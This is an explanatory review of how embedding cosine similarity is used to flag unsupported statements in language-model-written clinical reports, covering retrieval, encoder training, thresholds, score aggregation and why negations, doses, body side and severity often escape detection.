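# Embedding similarity as a measure of hallucination in generated clinical reports

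## What is being compared when a generated clinical report is checked against its sources?

Embedding similarity measures how closely two pieces of text resemble each other in meaning. Researchers and software developers use it to automatically check clinical reports written by a language model. A program turns each sentence of the report into a list of numbers, does the same for the notes the report is based on, and measures how close the lists are to each other. A sentence with nothing close to it in the notes is suspected of being a hallucination, a statement that the notes do not support.

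*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) includes a hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that covers events between admission and discharge, which a language model wrote from the clinical notes of a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. The text reads smoothly and covers his gallstones, antibiotics, septic shock, breathing tube, a procedure to drain the bile duct, and recovery. The team's automatic checker, also called VeriFact, found support in the notes for 27 of the text's 30 individual statements. One of the other three gives worsening septic shock as the reason for the breathing tube, while the nursing notes record an intubation for a procedure. The other two are that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and that he was vomiting on arrival. The checker found neither in the notes it retrieved.

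These three statements look like the rest of the report, so someone has to go back to the notes to check them. A long hospital stay can produce thousands of notes, according to *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026). Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians judge 13,290 statements, with three clinicians judging each one, and this took 1,618 hours. That is roughly two and a half minutes per judgment, or more than an hour for the 30 statements about the man with cholangitis. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) kept each source text to at most 4,000 characters, but their medical annotators still needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary.

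Hospitals already have such tools in their record systems. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes how clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 model-written summaries with the physicians' own. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 1,028 people at a European university hospital began using within five months. Users sent less feedback once the tool became routine, and Yuksel argues for automated monitoring to compensate.

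### Where the source text comes from

Yuksel's assistant relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from passages fetched for the task instead of from memory alone. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Accurate Retrieval of Patient Information* divides the basic version into indexing, retrieval and generation. In indexing, the software cuts the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers and stores the lists. In retrieval, it converts the request in the same way and picks the few passages whose numbers are nearest. In generation, the model receives the request and those passages and writes the text. The medical assistant in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* picks passages using cosine similarity, the same formula that a similarity check later applies to the finished text.

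Retrieval can also be much simpler. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used patient identifiers to fetch the notes for 52 admissions at a group of five London hospitals. Their program joined the documents from each stay into one text, in the order they were written. Some texts exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the program split each of these into five overlapping chunks and had the model remove the repetition. The team also left out some nursing notes and board-round entries, which the doctors considered less informative.

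The model therefore received only a selection from the record. The sentences or passages it is given to write from are the source sentences, and a source check compares the report only with these. A fact that appears only in one of the excluded nursing notes is outside the source, even if it is true.

### Support, truth and omission

In work on source checking, a hallucination is a statement in a generated report that its source text does not support. A reader can mostly check for support by comparing the two texts. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a summary that includes "leg ultrasound negative" when nothing in the source supports it. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more broadly as any misleading medical content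 that a model generates, including bad advice from a chatbot that had no source.

Support can be missing because the source contradicts the report. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a reviewer caught a summary with a positive HINTS exam, an eye-movement test for patients with vertigo, when the result was negative. Or the source may contain nothing on the subject. The same study counted 11 cases of invented outpatient follow-up, among them visits to rheumatology and neurology that appeared nowhere in the original note. (It files contradictions under "inaccuracy" and keeps "hallucination" for inventions. Under a definition by support, both are hallucinations.)

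A statement can also be true of the patient but absent from the text the model received. Clinicians often make such statements. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 encounters from an AI scribe, software that drafts a note from the recorded consultation for the clinician to edit. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change with no basis in the model's input. The clinician may have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a colleague, and the researchers stress that these edits are "not necessarily inaccurate". Hegselmann and colleagues found 286 hallucinations in 100 summaries written by doctors, because they counted only one section of the record as the source. They warn against reading these as errors.

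Nobody can tell an invented claim from a true one that is missing from the source by comparing only the report and the source. Chung and colleagues label both Not Addressed. VeriFact gave this label to the statement that the man with cholangitis had vomited, but he may well have vomited without anyone writing it down.

A report can also be false even though its source fully supports it. Patient records contain misdiagnoses and outdated passages that someone copied forward, and Chung and colleagues point out that an error can persist in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a new one. If a report repeats such an error, no comparison with the source will catch it, because the two agree.

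People disagree about how far support extends, and the answer changes the results a great deal. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), writing for the documentation vendor Augnito, arrange the cases by difficulty in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. Few people would object when a patient reports "pain after every meal" and the note has "postprandial pain", or when a patient takes Glucophage and the note lists metformin, the drug's generic name. The case is less obvious when a patient describes burning stomach pain and antacid use, and the note gives a likely peptic ulcer. Vachhani and colleagues accept that inference as supported.

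They then ran an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a claim, over notes from 100 consultations. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge was told to accept only explicit statements. It fell to 9.1% when the judge was given medical reference material and told to accept paraphrase and reasonable inference. A vendor has an interest in the lower figure, but human annotators found a rate of 10.4%, which suggests that clinicians also count paraphrase and reasonable inference as support.

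Omission, where the report leaves out something important from the source, is a separate fault from hallucination. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked model-written consultation notes for both. To find hallucinations, they looked in the consultation transcript for evidence supporting each of 12,999 note sentences. To find omissions, they went through 49,590 transcript sentences and checked whether the clinically relevant ones were reflected in the note. A check that starts from the report's sentences looks only for hallucinations, so it would pass a discharge summary that gave the patient's age correctly and nothing else.

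### How sentences become comparable

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a sentence, placed so that sentences of related meaning lie close together. The model that turns the sentence into its embedding is the encoder. The list has the same length whatever the sentence: the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers for a three-word finding and for a forty-word one alike. The individual numbers have no plain meaning. What matters is where one embedding lies in relation to others, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

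cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|)

The product a·b comes from multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. If each sentence had only two numbers, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) would give a·b = 12 + 12 = 24. Both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, so a and b point in nearly the same direction. For a = (3, 4) and c = (4, −3), the product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the two are at a right angle. Doubling every number in b doesn't change its cosine with a, because it doubles both the product and the length of b.

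An encoder has to learn where to put sentences, and it learns from pairs of texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe the standard method, contrastive learning. The trainers take a text x, a partner y⁺ that belongs with it and a number of texts yᵢ⁻ that do not, and they adjust the encoder so as to make this quantity small:

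loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/t) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/t) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/t) ) ]

The function s is the similarity of two embeddings, normally their cosine or dot product, and t is a constant, the "temperature", that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose t is 0.1 and x is compared with its partner and one unrelated text. If x has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with the unrelated text, the loss is about 0.002. If it has 0.8 with both, the loss is 0.69. Lowering the loss makes the embeddings of partners more similar to each other than to those of unrelated texts.

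Embedding similarity depends on which texts were paired when the encoder was trained. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the pairs are texts that already appear together, such as the title and body of a web page, the title and abstract of a paper, or a question and its answer in a forum. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025) lists the same kinds of pair for several widely used encoders. These paired texts share a subject, which is a much weaker relation than entailment, where the truth of one text guarantees the truth of the other. Some training data is labelled for entailment and contradiction, but *QureRadEmbed* (2026), a study of radiology reports, notes that the broad training goals of general encoders do not specify how much a wrong side, severity or measurement should count.

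Embeddings are popular because they are fast. BERT, a language model, compares two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). *Sentence-BERT* adapts BERT to process each sentence once, on its own. It computes the 10,000 embeddings in about five seconds, and comparing them by cosine similarity takes another hundredth of a second. A program can therefore quickly compare every sentence of a discharge summary with every sentence of a long record.

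### Sources, references and other patients' reports

The cosine formula accepts any two texts, and many published similarity figures for clinical reports do not measure closeness to the source at all.

Some methods compare the generated text directly with its sources. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) breaks both the summary and the patient's record into short propositions and compares each proposition in the summary with every one in the record. Outside medicine, *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) takes the highest cosine similarity between a model's response and any of the documents retrieved for it. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares the sentences of an answer with the retrieved passages.

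A reference-based metric compares the generated report with one that a clinician wrote about the same patient. The common ones are ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual words in context. A high score means that the generated report is similar to the clinician's. But the clinician may have used facts that the model never received, and a model that learns to include such details will score well while making them up.

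Hegselmann and colleagues trained LED, an older summarization model, on some 80,000 doctor-written summaries. It reached a BERTScore of 88.11, compared with 86.37 for GPT-4, which had no examples to imitate. But when medical experts rated consistency with the source, GPT-4 scored clearly higher than a LED model with less of the same training. Hegselmann and colleagues attributed the reversal to how faithfully LED had reproduced the doctors' summaries, including their shortcomings.

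The definition of a hallucination can depend on which text the report is compared with. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. By that definition, a statement that the notes fully support can count as a hallucination because the clinician left it out of the reference. Other studies report comparisons with both the reference and the source. *AgenticSum* (2026) gives BERTScore and an LLM judge's rating of each summary against the clinical note, but only the rating assesses whether the note supports the summary.

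A few systems compare the report with something other than its source or a reference. To reduce hallucination, the pathology system in *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (2026) finds the training report most similar to the generated one. If their cosine similarity exceeds 0.85, it replaces the generated text with the training report. High similarity in this case shows that the generated text resembles a report on another case.

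*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) checked individual tokens against the source, treating a token as suspect if it was not "close" to any part of it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the same reasoning in machine translation, where low similarity to the original indicates that a translation has drifted from it. These methods all assume that text close to the source is supported by it and that text far from the source is not. Sinha notes that this works only if hallucinations differ in meaning from faithful text in a way the method can detect, and that developers had been relying on this without rigorous tests.

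## How does a similarity score become a hallucination flag?

A short calculation turns the assumption that supported text lies close to its source into a flag on a particular sentence. The program needs the report, the source text, an encoder and a threshold, and it works in this order:

1. It splits the report into sentences r₁ to rₙ and the source text into sentences s₁ to sₘ.
2. It runs every sentence on both sides through the encoder to get its embedding.
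3. It computes the cosine between each report sentence and every source sentence.
4. For each report sentence it keeps the highest of these cosines as the similarity score: score(rᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, sⱼ).
5. It flags the sentence as a possible hallucination if the score is below the threshold.
6. It divides the number of flagged sentences by n, which gives a rate for the whole report.

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the first four steps to summaries that language models wrote of chest X-ray findings and online conversations between doctors and patients. They scored each summary sentence by its highest cosine similarity to any source sentence. This score was a baseline for their own method, which uses the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. They set no threshold for the similarity score and judged it by how well it ranked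 the sentences. A hospital could also use the ranking to have a clinician read the lowest-scoring sentences first, but someone would still have to decide where to stop.

### A small example

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the report sentence has the embedding r = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the program has retrieved three source sentences. All four embeddings have length 1, so the cosine is the dot product a·b. Programs often rescale embeddings to length 1 for this reason, as *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) does.

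| Source sentence | Product with r | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 + 0 + 0 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 0.6 + 0 | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |

The similarity score is 0.96, so the sentence passes at a threshold of 0.85. Suppose the retrieval step had missed the third source sentence. The highest remaining cosine would be 0.80, and the program would flag the sentence, even though the report and the patient's record were unchanged. A flag can therefore result from a failed search when the model invented nothing.

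A second sentence in the report with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) would have cosines of 0.60, 0 and 0.36 with the three sources. Its score would be 0.60, and the program would flag it with or without the third source. The rate for this two-sentence report would be 50% if retrieval found all three source sentences and 100% if it missed the third.

### Sentences, passages or whole texts

A program can produce one embedding for each sentence, for a paragraph or for a complete report. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* applies the 0.85 cutoff to whole reports. The drawback of using a single embedding for a longer text is that one false sentence among twenty may hardly change it.

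Comparing whole texts can give a very different result from comparing them sentence by sentence. In *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer*, researchers had three chatbots rewrite 26 sets of patient leaflets. The rewrites had average cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.85 with the originals when compared as whole texts. But sentence-by-sentence comparison with a cutoff of 0.70 gave a precision of only 0.10 to 0.15, meaning that roughly 10 to 15% of the rewritten sentences had a close match in the original. You could not tell from the whole-text scores alone how few sentences matched. Part of the gap may come from the vectors, because the whole-text scores are based on shared runs of three to five characters and use no embeddings.

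Long texts can also exceed the encoder's input limit. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested several hallucination checks that need little compute on general, non-medical text. Their similarity check used one embedding for the whole source and one for the whole answer or summary. The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default ignores everything after the first 256 tokens, or roughly 1,200 characters of English. The median document in their summarization test had 3,458 characters, so about two thirds of its text had no effect on the score.

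The input limit can also differ between parts of the same software. *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a post by luciancap001 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that an encoder's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, allowed twice the limit given in the encoder's description. A developer who compares long passages has to check which limit applies.

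Sentences rarely reach the embedding model's input limit, and flagging them individually lets the clinician see where to look. But splitting a report into sentences can remove context that a sentence needs. "It resolved by day three" could refer to a fever, a rash or a kidney injury, and its embedding contains nothing from the sentence before.

### The closest source sentence or an average

Taking the maximum similarity means that a report sentence needs only one close source sentence to pass. This suits clinical records, where a fact may appear only once among thousands of sentences. Averaging over all the source sentences would lower the score, because most of them are about other things. In the small example, the average is 0.79, so the report sentence would fail the 0.85 threshold despite its near match.

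A compromise is to average only the few highest similarity scores. In the example, the two highest average 0.88, so the sentence passes. Liang and colleagues had three language models assess the risk of bias in 97 published clinical trials and explain each answer. For each explanation, a keyword search fetched up to five passages from the trial report, and the program recorded both the highest cosine and the average, along with which passage was closest. If the highest is well above the average, the explanation is close to only one or two of the passages, and if the two figures are similar, it is about equally close to all of them.

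Liang and colleagues used these numbers only as a diagnostic. The study's hallucination rates come from an LLM judge that checked whether the passages supported the answer.

Adding source sentences can raise the maximum similarity but never lower it, so the same report will get the same number of flags or fewer when the program retrieves more text, even if the extra text doesn't support the report.

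### The encoder sets the scale

A threshold can be interpreted only if the encoder is named. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2024), in *IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024*, tested six encoders on short general texts (machine translations, paraphrases and word definitions). They compared each generated text with a single reference text, so they did not need to take a maximum. They tried every threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that classified the most examples correctly.

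The best thresholds ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. In one of the two parts of the competition, the best threshold was 0.79 for the encoder BGE-Base and 0.90 for E5-Base, so a cosine of 0.85 would count as supported with BGE-Base but as a hallucination with E5-Base. The best threshold for a single encoder also shifted by up to 0.04 between the two parts.

Bendahman and colleagues also graded their flags by distance from the threshold. A text got a hallucination probability of 1 if it fell short by more than 0.05, 0.66 if it fell short by 0.05 or less, 0.33 if it passed by 0.05 or less, and 0 if it passed by more. These values are a rule of thumb, not measured error rates, but they distinguish a narrow failure from a clear one, which a plain flag does not.

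The medical systems vary less in their choice of encoder. Yan and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and the pathology system all use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose encoder. Their scores still aren't interchangeable, because one system compares sentences, another compares explanations with passages, and the third compares complete reports.

### From sentence scores to a score for the report

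Some systems score a report by averaging the scores of its sentences. Suppose a discharge summary has twenty sentences, of which nineteen score 0.90 and one scores 0.40. The average is (19 × 0.90 + 0.40)/20 = 0.875. If the threshold is 0.85, the summary is not flagged, even though the sentence that scored 0.40 most needed checking.

Taking the lowest score instead would give 0.40 and fail the summary. Faujdar and Kadvani compared the average and the minimum, using an entailment model instead of cosine similarity. They scored each sentence against every passage of the source and kept the highest score, then combined the sentence scores each way. The minimum was more sensitive to a single unsupported sentence, while the average was better at ranking whole summaries by reliability. In clinical letters, the minimum could also fail a whole letter because of a harmless line such as "Thank you for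 seeing this patient", which may have no counterpart in the notes.

The rate in step 6 partly avoids both problems. At a threshold of 0.85, the discharge summary has one flagged sentence in twenty, or 5%. But the rate gives every sentence the same weight, so an invented penicillin allergy counts the same as an invented greeting. It is more useful for comparing many reports or tracking changes over time than for checking a single report, where a clinician needs to see the flagged sentences.

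### Similar names, different calculations

Published systems from 2025 and 2026 use variants of this algorithm under names such as "faithfulness" and "hallucination risk". These names reveal little about what the program calculates, or even whether it uses embeddings.

Goswami, Zareei and colleagues (2026), in *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis*, describe a program for Project ECHO, in which specialists advise community clinicians in online sessions. The program uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about the session transcripts. The answers concern what clinicians said in the sessions, so they are not reports on a patient. The program then calculates a score called faithfulness:

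faithfulness = 0.6 × highest embedding similarity + 0.4 × word overlap

The first part is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the whole answer and that of any retrieved passage. These are true sentence embeddings, again from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The second part is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

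Suppose an answer has 30 different words, all of which appear in a passage with 200 different words, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.85. The Jaccard overlap is 30/200 = 0.15, so the faithfulness score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.57. Although the passage contains every word of the answer, the score is low because the passage is much longer. An answer that shares no words with the passage can't score above 0.60, however close its embedding. A threshold of 0.85 chosen for plain cosine similarity would therefore make no sense for this score.

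The program also shows a "hallucination risk", which doesn't use embeddings. It is the share of the answer's meaningful words that do not appear in the retrieved passages. The program labels the risk low below 0.3 and high above 0.6. The answer in the example, whose faithfulness is 0.57, would have a hallucination risk of 0.

Goswami and colleagues split their transcripts into passages of up to 512 tokens. They do not mention changing the encoder's default limit of 256 tokens. If that limit applied, the second half of a full-length passage would not affect its embedding, and the program could match a statement from that half only through an overlapping passage.

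The Unsupported Sentence Ratio follows the basic algorithm more closely, but its vectors are not embeddings. The ratio is the share of answer sentences whose highest cosine similarity with the retrieved text is below 0.22. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026) developed it in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems* for PARROT AI, a Polish project to build a digital assistant for doctors. They had six language models answer 500 questions from the United States medical licensing exam and supplied passages from medical textbooks for most of the prompts.

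The program makes the vectors with TF-IDF, a method that counts short runs of characters and gives more weight to runs that are rare across the texts. By this measure, "hypertension" is close to "hypertensive" because they share most of their letters in the same order, but far from "high blood pressure", which means the same thing. The study used embeddings only to find the textbook passages, not to calculate the ratio.

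Most models had ratios between 75% and 100%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step clinical reasoning, the ratio was about 95% or higher. Even when the prompt required a citation for every claim, it stayed at 87 to 88% for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Pawlik and Deniziak explain that the models added reasoning that went beyond the wording of the textbooks, and that a high ratio does not necessarily mean clinical errors. That is reasonable, but it limits the ratio's use as a flag, because a reader still has to verify nearly the whole answer if almost nine sentences in ten are marked.

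The dental report generator *MedFusionT5* has a much lower "hallucination rate", 2.42%. Its developers counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each generated report that did not appear in a reference report, weighting single words at 60% and pairs at 40%. This calculation uses no embeddings, retrieved source or threshold, so comparing its result with the 87% from the exam study would not show which system invents more.

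### Why developers use similarity scores

The main attraction of a similarity check is its speed on ordinary hardware. On a laptop without a graphics processor, Faujdar and Kadvani's similarity check handled about 58 texts a second, while their entailment model managed 3.9. The difference grows when a program compares every report sentence with every passage in the record. For a report of 40 sentences and a record of 125 passages, the similarity check encodes 165 texts, while an entailment model processes 5,000 pairs. At those speeds, the similarity check would take about three seconds and the entailment model about 21 minutes.

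An encoder this small can also run inside a hospital, so patient notes don't have to leave it. Goswami and colleagues run their whole program locally, including the language model. Pawlik and Deniziak excluded commercial models such as GPT-4 from their study because of European and American privacy law.

The same texts, encoder and settings also give the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas an LLM judge may answer differently when someone rewords the prompt or runs it again. Pawlik and Deniziak chose a fixed calculation to keep a judge's interpretation from affecting the results. Repeatability makes it easier to compare two versions of a report generator, since any change in the score must come from the texts. A repeatable score can still be wrong, because a fixed calculation will repeat its mistakes.

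A developer can compute the score without examples labelled as supported or hallucinated. Bendahman and colleagues turned to embeddings partly because the competition's 60,000 training examples had no labels. They still needed labels to choose the threshold, and used 1,080 examples that human annotators had judged.

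## Why can a false statement score high?

A false sentence passes a similarity check if at least one source sentence is close enough to it. This often happens because a language model may get a detail wrong but the subject right. If a report wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, the patient's notes may also contain a sentence about penicillin allergy. The embeddings reflect the shared subject but may barely reflect the word that makes the report false. A false sentence can also pass because the model copied it accurately from a document about another patient.

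The sentences in each of these invented pairs share nearly all their words, but a clinician would act on them very differently:

| Error | Source sentence | Report sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | She has no penicillin allergy. | She has a penicillin allergy. |
| Dose | He takes 2.5 mg of warfarin a day. | He takes 25 mg of warfarin a day. |
| Side | The scan shows a mass in the left kidney. | The scan shows a mass in the right kidney. |
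| Severity | She has mild aortic stenosis. | She has severe aortic stenosis. |
| Timing | He had a stroke after stopping warfarin. | He stopped warfarin after having a stroke. |

### Why small words have little weight

Many of the text pairs used to train an encoder share only a subject. The encoder can therefore lower its loss by placing a text about penicillin allergy closer to its partner than to texts about knee replacements, without taking the word "no" into account. Once it does this, the loss is close to zero, so more examples of that kind would hardly change the encoder. Training pushes it to separate "no allergy" from "allergy" only if the data presents them as texts that don't belong together.

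The human ratings that researchers use to test encoders also depend heavily on subject. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. Sentences on different subjects get 0, sentences that share a subject but are not equivalent get 0.2, and sentences that differ only in unimportant details get 0.8. The scale has no rule for negation. *MTEB* (2022), a widely used collection of encoder tests, includes a pair rated 3.2 out of 5 in which one sentence has "no man standing in the background" and the other has an old man standing there. Raters are sometimes stricter, and gave only 0.8 out of 5 to "then the captain was gone" and "then the captain came back".

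Encoders do register negation to some extent. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured this in models that match text with images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and in a fairly consistent direction from one phrase to the next. But a move of that size has little effect on the cosine. For two embeddings of length 1 that lie a distance d apart,

cos = 1 − d²/2

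With d = 0.31, the cosine is 1 − d²/2 = 0.95, well above a threshold of 0.85. The distance would have to reach about 0.55 before the program flagged the sentence. According to the study, the embedding contains the negation, and the error comes from how the similarity calculation uses it. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) adds that contrastive training never pushes such a model to reject a concept that the text rules out. Both studies concern image search, so the 31% may not hold for a clinical text encoder, but the formula applies to any encoder.

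### Negation

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, had language models extract facts from pathology and radiology reports. They used cosine similarity to compare the extracted text with human annotators' answers. Before choosing an encoder, they tried three on short phrases. Four of the pairs were:

| Pair | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
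|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Suspicion of tumour / Metastasis | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but all three encoders gave them a lower score than the two opposite statements about a tumour, so no threshold could accept the heart attack pair and flag the tumour pair. The encoder trained on medical text gave the highest scores to the two pairs of opposites, so its medical training did not help it with negation. Spaanderman and colleagues chose it anyway because it did better on abbreviations, most synonyms and words in other languages. They recommended handling negation with separate rule-based fields.

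The longer a sentence is, the smaller the share of it that one word makes up. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) took a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations that begins by saying additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The reversal scored higher than the harmless rewording, perhaps partly because it added one word instead of two. This is a single example from legal text, but clinical sentences can be just as long.

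Cao tested the same weakness on a larger scale, using eight recent general-purpose encoders and everyday English. The data were sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether each encoder placed the first sentence closer to its partner or to its negation.

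When people had rated two sentences as nearly or fully equivalent, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in 23% of cases on average. The negation was closer about half the time when people had rated the two sentences as roughly equivalent, and in 99% of cases when the sentences were about different things. The cosine between a sentence and its negation was between 0.6 and 1 for every encoder.

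The 99% figure is a particular problem for a check that keeps only the highest cosine. Most sentences in a patient's record are about other subjects, so if the notes rule out a penicillin allergy and the report asserts one, the closest source sentence is likely to be the one that contradicts the report. An invented rheumatology appointment may have no close match, because the notes never mention rheumatology. The check is therefore more likely to miss a contradiction than an invention on a new subject.

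A false statement can still score high when a method compares medical terms instead of whole sentences. Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025), in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, compared 115 draft reports by junior radiologists with the final versions approved by senior radiologists. One of their methods extracts the medical terms from both reports and counts exact matches. For each remaining term in the final report, it adds the highest similarity with any unmatched term in the draft, then divides the total by the number of terms in the final report. "Back muscle spasm" and "no back muscle spasm" contain the same term, so the method treats them as a perfect match. The scores clustered near a perfect match even when the radiologists' ratings did not.

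Pearson and colleagues also asked four language models to rate the similarity of two reports out of 10. Llama 3.1's average rating was 9.7 for identical reports and 8.7 for reports that differed by one negation. The other three models lowered their ratings by only 0.2 to 0.4. All four were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the request was part of the difficulty, because two reports that disagree about one finding are still similar overall. Rating their similarity is different from checking whether one report supports a statement in the other.

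### Numbers, side, severity and timing

A number can change tenfold without moving the embedding far. Kersting and colleagues used SONAR, an encoder with a matching decoder that turns embeddings back into text. They took a sentence estimating the cost of a proposed regulation at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 to $87 million. Ten times, they added a little random noise to its embedding and decoded the result. All ten decoded sentences were still about the same costs and included the $29 million, but none had the correct range. The new ranges included $77 to $87 million, $7.7 to $8.7 million and $7,700 to $8,700.

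The decoder may have caused some of these errors. Still, the experiment suggests that sentences with very different numbers can have similar embeddings if they share a subject. A dose of 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg is the same kind of change.

Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the general encoder that *QureRadEmbed* adapts for radiology reports, showed similar weaknesses. Each test item had a description, a match and a near match that differed in one respect. The encoder had to place the true match closer to the description, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right 52.1% of the time when the difference was in size and 66.1% when it was in the side of the body. After a first stage of training on radiology reports, its average was still only 65.6% on a wider test of ten attributes, including severity and change over time.

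Differences can also interfere with one another because the cosine combines them into one number. After a second stage of training, the encoder got 99.6% of triplets right when only one attribute changed. But when the side changed together with size, severity or the number of lesions, descriptions of opposite sides were on average closer than descriptions of the same side. A nodule of the correct size in the wrong lung could therefore score higher than one of a different size in the correct lung.

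### Encoders trained to notice these differences

Developers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the differences that matter. Cao does this without retraining the encoder. The cosine is a sum of contributions, one from each position in the two embeddings. For each position k, Cao calculates how much more it contributes to the similarity of a sentence with its paraphrase than with its negation, and averages this over a set of training examples. After rescaling so that the largest average is 1, the result vₖ determines the weight of that position:

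weight of position k ∝ exp(a·vₖ)

The constant a sets how heavily the method weights positions that register negation. With a = 2, the most useful position gets about seven times the weight of one that makes no difference.

On the simple negations described above, the weights raised the average accuracy of the eight encoders from 77.3% to 81.9%. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell by only about one percentage point, so the encoders could still match texts by subject almost as well. Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which the encoder must find the correct paraphrase among three sentences that combine negations with opposites. Random guessing would score 33%. With 1,000 training examples, average accuracy rose from 59% to 75%, and 200 examples worked nearly as well. The best encoder in the study, a much larger one built on a language model, improved from 82% to 87%, which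 still leaves about one error in eight on general text with no drug names or doses.

Older encoders did much worse. On the same test, all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the three that Spaanderman and colleagues tried, went from 32% to 46%. Cao did not test all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder that several of the medical systems use.

Other researchers retrain the encoder on sentences that differ in negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) lists one encoder trained further on 50,000 triplets of such sentences and another trained further on 80,000 sentence pairs. It also introduces a third, HedgeMPNet.

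Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, retrained a model that finds chest X-rays from a text description. They paired each training image and its description with an image and description of the opposite condition, so the model had to separate "effusion" from "no effusion". Its accuracy rose by nearly 15% on descriptions with a negation and fell slightly on positive ones. The study covered only pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and tested the model on 70 images.

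QureRadEmbed covers more attributes, including size, side, location, severity and timing. Its developers used about 1.1 million chest X-ray reports and 174,000 CT reports. A language model extracted the stated attributes, and fixed rules converted agreement and disagreement into target scores. The later stages of training used descriptions that differed in one attribute, then in two.

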